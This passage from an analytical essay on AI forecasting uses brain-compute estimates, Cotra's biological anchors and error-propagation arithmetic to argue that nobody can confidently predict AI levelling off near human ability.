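Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compared the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge took 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

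An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so by Carlsmith's best guess a single chip could match a brain's speed. But storing a brain's memory would take about 1,250 H100s if, as Moravec assumed, each of its 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. Someone would also have to create the software before any number of chips could run such a system.

### The price of a brain

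A research project called AI Impacts turned the brain's speed into a date. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates when hardware will do as much computing as a brain for the same money, using the formula

T = log(H/C) / log(R).

T is the number of years from 2017, H is the computing per dollar at which hardware would compete with a person, C is the computing per dollar available in 2017, and R is the factor by which computing per dollar grows each year.

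AI Impacts calculated H by assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, that a person's time costs $100 an hour, and that hardware lasts three years. Paying $100 an hour around the clock for three years costs $2.6 million, so H is between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second per dollar. C was between 3 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁰, and R was between 1.16 and 1.78.

The lowest H and the highest C give the earliest date. H/C is then 0.13, and log(0.13)/log(1.16) is −14, so hardware would have reached the brain's price in about 2003. With the highest H and the lowest C, H/C is 433 and T is 41 years, which gives the latest date, 2058. Both results use the slow growth rate because it moves the date further from the present in either direction. At the fast rate, the same inputs give a range of only about 2014 to 2028.

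AI Impacts warned against giving much weight to the endpoints of the range. When it treated each input as a spread of likely values, the range narrowed to between 14 years before the estimate and 22 years after it. When it used a much broader set of brain estimates, the range widened to between 31 years before and 99 years after. AI Impacts estimated a 30 percent chance that hardware matching the brain's computing power at a similar cost already existed in 2017, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 percent chance that it would arrive later.

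If H, the brain estimate, is wrong by a factor of ten, the formula's date moves by about 16 years at the slow growth rate and by four at the fast one. As long as hardware keeps improving, the error only makes the forecast too early or too late. If hardware stops improving first, the same error could mean that machines never reach human-level ability without better software.

### From a lifetime to a training run

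Matching a brain's speed depends on the computation available to run a system. Training the system takes far more computation, because the developer has to run it over and over. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

The simplest estimate of training cost treats a person's upbringing as a training run. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does

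10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

between birth and full adulthood. With the rest of Carlsmith's main range, the total is anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Developers have trained models with well over 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much and Grok 4 about 500 times. If a lifetime's computation had been enough with the methods of 2020, some company would probably have built a human-level system by then, since 10²⁴ FLOP was affordable.

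A human lifetime of learning isn't enough to bring a neural network to human level, partly because a baby doesn't start from nothing. Evolution has already shaped its brain, and it may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn. Networks also learn much less from each example than people do. Cotra (2020) calculated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and that AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Neither was close to human level outside its own field.

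A developer can afford to use more computation on training than a person uses to learn, though. Each person has to learn everything afresh, while a developer pays for training once and can then copy the result onto any number of machines. A training run that used 1,000 lifetimes of computation would be wasteful for one robot, but spread over a million robots it would come to a thousandth of a lifetime each.

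### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI* how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is not quite the same as human-level AI, but Cotra used the human brain to estimate the computation needed. Nobody knew which biological quantity to compare a training run with, so Cotra tried six and gave each a weight.

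| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised about 1,000-fold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
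| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra used a formula that can be written as

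training compute = F × h × N.

F is the number of FLOP the system uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in a second. Cotra set this at about 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's rate, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. The remaining factor, h, is the horizon, which is how much experience the system needs to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for learning to complete sentences but may be years for learning to run a company.

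With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOP. Training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes roughly a thousand times more computing power. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

A modest change in assumptions can greatly change the horizon. In one of Cotra's examples, a developer devotes a fixed share of the training data to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to skills that take decades. If the share is 80 percent, the average horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the share to 20 percent raises the average to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computing power.

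The evolution anchor is cruder. Cotra assumed that our ancestors had, on average, the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment. At 10,000 FLOP per second each, they did 10²⁵ FLOP every second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ in total. Cotra meant this mainly as a very generous allowance for the computation needed, because natural selection doesn't minimise the computation it uses, and AI had already learned to recognise objects with far less than evolution used.

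The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. The weights narrow this range somewhat, but Cotra chose them by judgement and expected other people to choose differently. Even the two anchors with the most weight, the short and medium horizons, are more than three orders of magnitude apart.

### What the anchors got wrong

According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of price, spending and software to estimate a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that the 2052 date no longer looked plausible and went through the inputs to see which had been wrong.

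Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices held up well. The main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow about 30 percent a year but which grew about 200 percent, or threefold. Cotra admitted to having done "very little research" on algorithms. The estimate relied mostly on one study of an image-recognition task, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, and Cotra then assumed slower progress for harder problems. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. Cotra also left out the trend towards longer training runs. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by the forecast.

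Alexander thinks the anchors themselves mattered little, because dropping all of them except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast date. That is a fair defence of a forecast in which growth continues. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by only about three years. But predicting what AI will be like when computing power stops growing depends on the requirement itself, and faster progress hasn't shown whether Cotra estimated it correctly.

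Recent training runs provide some evidence. GPT-6 Astra's run, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, was the largest discussed so far. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, it rose about 700-fold, so matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is well above the lifetime anchor and a little below the short-horizon one. Anyone who thinks today's best models are already human-level should conclude that the medium-horizon figure was too high by more than four orders of magnitude, while anyone who thinks they fall well short should put less weight on the lifetime anchor. People who agree on all these numbers can therefore still disagree about the requirement, because they have different views of what counts as human-level.

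Alexander draws a different lesson about horizons. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and since they did not become AGI on the way, Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out. This seems to mix up two things. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example, while Alexander is talking about the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, a very short exercise, can now do work that takes hours. That suggests that short lessons carry over to long tasks, which is what would have to happen for the short-horizon anchor to be right. (Developers now train models on longer tasks too, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

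In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander had raised a more basic objection. A Victorian scientist might notice that the moon travels through space and conclude that people will have spaceships once they can build ships as big as the moon. The moon's size is easy to measure but has nothing to do with how it stays up. The analogy works well against the nematodes but less well against the brain-sized network, because computation has turned out to matter a great deal for AI. It is still a good reason not to treat the brain's figure as a threshold.

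Some forecasters have therefore stopped basing their estimates on the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, instead estimates the requirement from the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The group thinks this is better evidence than comparisons with the brain, although it says brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, for instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. But a good date is weak evidence for the brain estimate behind it, because a forecast can get the requirement wrong and still get the date right if it is also wrong about how fast computing power grows. The newer method also involves a guess, because the group has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can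 replace a company's programmers.

### How wide the human range is

So far this section has treated "human-level" as a single point, but people's abilities vary. A system that matches a beginner may be far from matching an expert. If closing that gap takes much more computing power, AI is more likely to level off within it. Bostrom assumes the gap is tiny when he draws his line from the village idiot to Witten.

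AI Impacts has tested this idea in a series of studies, measuring how long AI took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people. It took nearly 50 years in chess, nearly 40 in draughts, at least 30 in Go and about 20 in StarCraft. In a standard test of image recognition, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

These are long periods, and the ones for board games are hard to reconcile with Bostrom's "few moments". Moravec estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War. At that rate, it doubled 25 times in 50 years, so the hardware available for chess improved about 30 million-fold while programs went from beginner to champion. The programs improved too, so the gap in effective compute between beginner and champion was even larger.

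Chess may make the range of human ability look wider than it is. Few people worked on computer chess for much of that time, and chess champions have spent decades on one narrow skill. The gap between a typical person and a good professional is smaller than the one between a novice and Kasparov. Image classification suggests a narrower range, but practice helps people only a little at that task, so there was less distance to cover.

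AI seems to have improved very quickly in a more recent case, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it grew about 4.6-fold (10^(8/12)) over those eight months, which is less than one order of magnitude, compared with more than seven for chess.

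The test shows whether a system can do something that people in general can do. It wasn't designed to separate an average person from a brilliant one, so we can't conclude from it that the human range is less than one order of magnitude wide. Developers may also have improved the particular skills it requires, which could raise the score quickly without much general progress. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100 percent, so the software around a model can add 30 points on its own.

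A third way to measure width is to count tasks. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, considered the gap between AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that closing this gap would take 10,000 times more effective compute, or about four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. This is a guess about an average over very different jobs.

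Human level has to be an average across tasks, because AI's abilities are so uneven. Moravec put a person's general ability to calculate at less than one instruction per second, but estimated that imitating the same person's brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power, but needed many orders of magnitude more to recognise a cat. A system that has just caught up with a typical person on most tasks will already be far ahead on some and still behind on others. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that learning on the job and learning from little data seemed especially plausible limitations of current methods. If computing power stopped growing at that point, people could reasonably describe the same system as below, at or above human level, depending on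 the work they wanted from it.

### Capability has no agreed unit

Nobody has a scale for AI ability like the one for temperature, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Scores usually show which of two systems is better at a test, but not how much better, since a gain of ten points may be trivial at one end of the scale and enormous at the other.

Statisticians often deal with this problem by converting scores with a logistic curve. If p is the share of questions a system gets right, its ability on this scale is log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms. Suppose the ARC-AGI-3 scores are shares of this kind. Moving from 1 percent to 70.3 percent is then a gain of 5.5 units, but if the earlier score was 0.1 percent, the gain is 7.8. The difference between 0.1 and 1 percent is too small to notice on an ordinary chart, yet it adds 2.3 units, about as much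 as moving from 20 percent to 70. A perfect score has no finite value on this scale. The choice of a logistic curve is also a convention, and another curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances.

Measuring ability by the length of tasks has a similar problem. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is a smaller step than going from eight hours to sixteen if we count hours, but the same size if we count doublings. Neither unit is wrong, but progress looks explosive in hours and may look steady in doublings.

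Effective compute at least lets us roughly compare the gaps between levels of ability, by how much more of it a system needs to get from one level to another. In the examples above, the factor is 4.6 for ARC-AGI-3, 10,000 for Davidson's range of tasks, and more than 30 million for chess. A forecaster who expects AI to stop "near human level" could mean any of these gaps, and the forecast is far bolder if they mean the smallest than if they mean the largest.

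## Why a plateau near human level is hard to forecast

Most people who expect AI to level off near human ability don't say how near. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* does, predicting that limits will kick in as soon as AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". If this is read as a claim about computing power, it means that AI would level off at between one tenth and ten times the compute needed for human-level ability. Although that range spans a factor of 100, a forecaster would have to know both the hardware ceiling and the human requirement much better than anyone does at present to be confident that AI would stop within it.

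### The argument step by step

Let C be the largest possible training run and R the human requirement, both at the date when computing power stops growing. The headroom ratio is C/R.

1. When computing power stops growing, AI's ability depends mainly on the headroom ratio.
2. AI is near human level only if this ratio lies in a band around 1, for example between about one-third and three.
3. Forecasters can't yet estimate either C or R to within an order of magnitude.
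4. A mistake about C doesn't usually come with a matching mistake about R.
5. Nothing we know of pulls the ratio towards 1.
6. The ratio therefore probably lies outside the band, and nobody should be confident that AI will level off near human ability.

Step 1 leaves out any software progress after hardware stops improving. Step 5 would fail if something tied the ceiling to human ability, which would be the special reason needed to forecast a plateau near that level with confidence.

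It is easier to work with the logarithm of the ratio:

D = log₁₀(C/R) = log₁₀ C − log₁₀ R.

D is how many orders of magnitude the ceiling is above the requirement. If D is 2, developers have a hundred times the compute they need for human level, and if D is −2, they have a hundredth of what they need. On a logarithmic scale, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low are errors of the same size.

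Suppose that a forecaster's uncertainty about each logarithm follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its spread, or standard deviation, is the distance on either side of the centre that contains about two-thirds of the probability. If the errors in C and R are independent, D follows a bell curve too, with a spread of

s_D = √(s_C² + s_R²).

If the spread is 1.5 orders of magnitude for the ceiling and 2 for the requirement, the combined spread is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. This is less than their sum, 3.5, because the errors sometimes partly cancel. The combined spread is always larger than either spread alone, and it depends mostly on the larger one. Halving the uncertainty about the ceiling would only reduce 2.5 to 2.1, and knowing the ceiling exactly would still leave 2, so better research on chips and power stations wouldn't be enough by itself to make the forecast reliable.

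Both inputs are rough, but neither exaggerates the uncertainty. The engineering and economic ceilings run from 10²⁸ to 10³² FLOP, which is about the middle 80 percent of a bell curve with a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The medians of Cotra's six biological anchors, with Cotra's weights, have a spread of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, so the assumed spread of 2 for the requirement favors a precise forecast.

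A bell curve is highest at its centre, where its height is about 0.4/s_D. If the band extends b orders of magnitude either side of human level, its width is 2b, and the chance that D falls inside it is at most

0.8 × b/s_D.

For b = 0.5 and s_D = 2.5, this is 16 percent, and it can't be higher wherever the centre of the curve is.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the same method outside AI to calculate the chance that solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival. They subtracted the logarithm of one technology's cost from that of the other and treated the errors as independent.

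### How small errors grow

If computing power starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g every year for T years, it ends at C₀ × gᵀ. A forecaster who expects it to triple every year when it actually quadruples will be wrong by a factor of (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18, after ten years. Someone who gets the growth rate right but expects growth to stop two years too early will be wrong by a factor of 4², or 16. A forecaster who makes both mistakes will expect growth by a factor of 3⁸ instead of 4¹⁰ and will be wrong by a factor of about 160, though neither mistake would seem unreasonable beforehand.

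Forecasts of effective compute are more fragile because they multiply more factors. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates, for chips, spending and algorithms. If each rate is 10 percent too low, the ten-year forecast is too low by a factor of about 24. They warn that with exponential growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that a median forecast may therefore not be much use to decision-makers.

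Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly such errors grow in practice. They collected the cost histories of 53 improving technologies, went back to earlier years in the data, and made more than 6,000 forecasts as if they didn't know what came next. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost after τ years is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

K is the typical size of one year's departure from the trend, and m is the number of years of data behind the forecast. The first term comes from the accumulation of yearly surprises. The second grows faster, because a forecaster who has misjudged the trend gets further from the truth every year. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, mainly because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for that.

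With the correction, a ten-year cost forecast has a spread of about 0.5 orders of magnitude for transistors and about 0.8 for memory chips. These errors are fairly small, so hardware prices on their own can be forecast to some extent. But a forecast of the largest training run also requires estimates of the budget and the year growth ends. Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the harder it was to predict, and none of the 53 technologies they studied improved as fast as training runs have grown.

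Errors in estimating algorithmic efficiency can be larger still. Suppose training runs stop growing in 2030 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch AI's best guess for the largest feasible run that year, and the requirement is Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. Whether the largest run meets that requirement depends on how much methods improve in those ten years. The rows below use Cotra's forecast, the rate that later data showed, and a still higher estimate for modern models that Genewein and colleagues cite.

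| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, 2020–2030 | Human requirement in 2030 (FLOP) | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10³³ | −4.0 |
| 3-fold | 5 × 10²⁹ | −0.4 |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ | +2.6 |

The three rows use the same ceiling and the same anchor, but developers end up with a ten-thousandth, a little under half, or 400 times the compute they need for human level. The middle row looks just like a forecast of a plateau near human level, and it is a reasonable central guess. But if the spread around it is 2.5 orders of magnitude, the chance that D lies within half an order of magnitude of zero is only 16 percent.

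Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's forecast went wrong because "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project", even when the forecaster does nearly everything else well. He also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had earlier thought the model was overconfident because Cotra entered variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values. Fixing an input leaves out the uncertainty about it, so the final answer looks more certain than it is. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

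### The chance of landing near human level

The table below shows the chance that D falls inside the near-human band. The first three columns of results assume the forecaster's best guess is that the ceiling equals the requirement, which is the most favourable case for a plateau near human level. The last column assumes the best guess is that hardware allows ten times as much compute as human level needs.

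| Spread of D, in orders of magnitude | Band of ±0.5, centre at 0 | Band of ±1, centre at 0 | Band of ±2, centre at 0 | Band of ±0.5, centre at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 68% | 95% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 68% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 31% | 58% | 15% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% | 50% | 13% |

A forecaster with a spread of 0.3 knows the headroom ratio to within a factor of two about two-thirds of the time. Depending on the centre, that forecaster could reasonably be 90 percent confident of a plateau near human level, or almost certain that there won't be one. At a spread of 2.5, the forecaster knows so little that moving the centre by an order of magnitude changes the chance of such a plateau by only about one percentage point.

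"Give or take a magnitude" means within ±1 order of magnitude. To be 90 percent confident of that, a forecaster needs a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is split equally between the ceiling and the requirement, each estimate has to be right to within a factor of 2.7 about two-thirds of the time. Carlsmith's main range for the speed of a brain covers a factor of 10,000, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to train a system.

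If computing power grows fourfold each year, it takes about 20 months to cross the band of ±0.5 orders of magnitude. AI would level off inside that band only if growth stopped during those 20 months. Better software makes the window even shorter by lowering the computing power required in the meantime. If growth stopped five years earlier or later, AI would be well outside the band.

### A late date or a different outcome

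Forecasters have often treated errors in estimating the computing power needed to match a human as unimportant, and for their purposes they were mostly right. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and said that changing this estimate by orders of magnitude would shift its dates by only relatively few years. At the pace of hardware progress at the time, a factor of 100 would shift them by about six years. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049, so even an underestimate of ten orders of magnitude would have made him only 26 years late.

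If human-level AI needs more computing power than forecast, growth in computing power can make up the difference, and the delay depends on how fast it grows. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by log 10/log 4, or about 1.7 years. Progress in chips alone is slower. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought less than a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil expected for 2023. If spending stays flat and performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, making up a factor of 100 takes about eleven years. If chips stop improving too, developers can make up the difference only by finding better methods.

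Kurzweil considered the possibility that growth in computing would end, but he thought computing would not approach its physical limits this century. An economic limit could also end that growth. If growth ends for any reason, a tenfold error in estimating the computing needed for human-level AI can leave AI below human level, or well above it, when the forecaster expected the two to be close.

Slower growth in compute may slow AI progress without stopping it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the effect on AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The model assumes that investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms, and that software progress can't accelerate on its own. Under these assumptions, the paper concludes that the time horizon's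 growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do 20-hour tasks and this horizon doubles every four months. After three doublings, or one year, it reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If compute grows at half its former rate, this takes two years. If compute stops growing, the horizon stays at 20 hours. An employer could wait out a one-year delay, but would need a different plan if progress stopped permanently. These results depend heavily on the assumption that software progress requires more compute. If researchers could improve algorithms without more chips, the horizon would keep growing.

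*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, objected that estimating the compute needed for AGI is the hard part of Cotra's forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. This objection matters little for the date when AGI arrives but a great deal for the level at which AI would stop, though nobody yet knows how far off Cotra's figure was.

### What happens when AI reaches the band

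These chances should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the spread is 2, the centre is 0 and the band is ±0.5. The forecaster begins with a 40 percent chance that AI stops below the band, 20 percent that it stops inside and 40 percent that it stops above. Then AI reaches the bottom of the band while computing power is still growing. This rules out every value of D below −0.5, and the two remaining chances have to be scaled up until they total 100 percent:

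- near human level: 19.7/59.9, or about 33 percent
- above human level: 40.1/59.9, or about 67 percent.

So it is reasonable to take a plateau near human level more seriously when AI gets there, because the chance of one has risen from 20 percent to 33. But the chance that AI goes further has risen in the same proportion and is still twice as large. Evidence that AI won't stop below human level doesn't help us tell whether it will stop at human level or go further.

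If AI reaches the middle of the band (D = 0) and computing power is still growing, stopping below that point is ruled out too. The chance of stopping in the rest of the band then falls from 33 percent back to 20 percent, and the chance of stopping above it is 80 percent. To become more confident of a plateau near human level, the forecaster would need evidence about what lies ahead, such as investors cancelling their next data centres or a chip generation that brings no improvement.

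### Distributions chosen by hand

All of these percentages come from distributions that somebody has to choose, and different choices can give very different answers. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used much the same method and estimated a 0.4 percent chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. The least likely step, at 16 percent, was running the AI equivalent of one person for less than $25 an hour.

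To get the 16 percent, they estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, with an 80 percent chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of this. They thought that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by no more than about two. Hardware would still be three orders short, so AGI would have to need at least a thousand times less computation than the brain. If the estimate follows a bell curve with 80 percent of its probability within four orders of the centre, its standard deviation is 3.1 orders and the chance of AGI needing so little is 17 percent, close to their figure.

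Using Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second instead of theirs, and changing nothing else, lowers the requirement by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Hardware then exceeds the requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of falling three short, and the chance of success rises from 17 percent to 79 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one input, about which careful people disagree by a factor of several hundred thousand.

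However, the chance of ending up near human level hardly changes. For a band of ±0.5, it is 8 percent with their brain estimate and 9 percent with Carlsmith's. The objection therefore seriously weakens any confident forecast that AI will fall short or overshoot. It has much less effect on the claim that AI is unlikely to end up near human level, because that depends on the spread and hardly at all on the centre.

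The spread is also a choice. A forecaster who thinks 2.5 is too large can use a smaller one, but would need to explain how they know the human requirement so well. The shape of the curve matters less. If D were equally likely to be anywhere between −4.3 and 4.3, which also gives a spread of 2.5, the chance that it falls within half an order of magnitude of zero would be 12 percent instead of 16.

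### Errors that move together

Step 4 of the argument assumes that errors in the ceiling and the requirement are more or less independent. If they are not, the formula for the spread needs another term:

s_D = √(s_C² + s_R² − 2ρ s_C s_R).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always rises when the other falls. With spreads of 1.5 and 2, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the spread of D from 2.5 to 1.8 and raises the chance of landing in the band of ±0.5 from 16 to 22 percent. A correlation of 0.9 raises that chance to 41 percent. Even a perfect correlation raises it only to 68 percent, because the two errors still differ in size.

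Different forecasting methods often make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, with forecasts from Wright's law, in which costs fall as total production grows. When one forecast was too high or too low, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two methods on the hardware ceiling is therefore much weaker support for it than it looks.

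But those were two forecasts of the same costs. Here, the ceiling depends on power stations, factories and budgets, while the requirement depends on how efficiently a machine can learn. It isn't obvious why someone who overestimates one should overestimate the other by the same factor. A mistake in the units would inflate both equally, for instance if a forecaster counted every 8-bit operation as a full-precision one, but that factor is unlikely to be several orders of magnitude.

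The errors can also move in opposite directions, which widens the spread. If algorithms improve faster than expected, the requirement falls, and the better products may persuade investors to pay for more chips, which raises the ceiling. Cotra's errors went in opposite directions. The one about training runs put the available compute too low, and the one about algorithms put the later requirement too high, so both made D look smaller than it was. With a correlation of −0.5, the spread of D is 3.0 and the chance of landing in the band drops to 13 percent.

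### A wider idea of human level

A defender of the plateau could accept all of this but argue that the band is much wider than half an order of magnitude on either side. This reply is stronger, because the answer depends almost as directly on the band's width as on the spread.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that the difference between a mouse and an average person seems far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. This suggests that humans occupy a very small part of the scale, yet AI took decades to get from beginner to champion in chess. The chance of a plateau within the human band depends on how much more compute AI needs to cross it. With a spread of 2.5 orders of magnitude and the band centred on the requirement, that chance would be 11 percent using the 4.6-fold growth in effective compute during AI's rise on the ARC-AGI-3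 games. It would be 58 percent using Davidson's factor of 10,000 for going from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, and 87 percent using the 30 million-fold improvement in chess hardware.

Anyone who thinks that the gap in chess is typical can therefore be fairly confident that AI would stop within the human range, but only because that prediction is much less specific. The band for chess runs from someone who has just learned the rules to a world champion. Davidson's band includes both AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and an employer or a government would want to know which of the two to expect.

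AI could also cross even a wide band in a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Epoch AI's GATE model also includes a forecast of this gap, so modellers do treat its width as something to estimate. If Davidson was right about the speed, growth would have to end within a window of about three years for AI to stay in the band. That could well happen, but it isn't safe to assume.

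### Missing the band on either side

None of this shows that AI will become more capable than people. When D is centred on zero with a spread of 2.5, AI has a 42 percent chance of stopping above the band of ±0.5 and the same chance of stopping below it. To consider one outcome more likely, a forecaster needs evidence about where the centre lies, or needs to see AI reach human level while computing power is still growing.

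Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if you count large groups of AI systems working together, because digital systems have advantages over people that increase with more compute. This claim about what machines can do with more compute needs its own evidence. They also say that it will remain difficult to predict when AI will plateau and at what level.

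The philosopher David Thorstad is much more doubtful about the upper end. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the case for self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on growth assumptions without enough support, and that the best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Bostrom, don't provide it. Someone can accept all of this and still reject a confident forecast of a plateau near human level, because the argument from the headroom ratio doesn't assume that AI improves itself or that growth accelerates. That argument would apply just as well if AI were more likely to stop far below human ability.

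## Reasons a plateau might fall near human level anyway

The headroom ratio argument rests on the assumption that nothing ties AI's final level to human ability. If something does, AI could stop near human level even if developers had computing power to spare, and the uncertainty about chips and brains would matter much less. AI might be tied to human ability because it learns from human writing, uses human concepts, has its work graded by human judges and earns money by doing human jobs. The brain may also be close to the best computer that physics allows.

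A cause supports a forecast of a plateau near human level only if it would stop AI at about that level in most kinds of work, rather than just make progress difficult.

### Learning from human writing

Language models gain most of their general knowledge by learning to predict the next word in text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write just as people do, mistakes included, so it seems natural that its ability would stop at about their level.

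*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that without more data, better chips and algorithms would only give us today's models faster. Likewise, a brilliant person who grew up in the rainforest would be very good at identifying plants but wouldn't suddenly discover quantum physics. The paper supposes that developers have already used a tenth of all books and internet text, and that models need exponentially more data for steady gains. Under those assumptions, each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount of ability, so using all the remaining text would add only as much as going from 1 percent of it to 10 percent did. The paper also argues that recording everyone's daily life would add little, because books already hold the most useful part of what people have learned.

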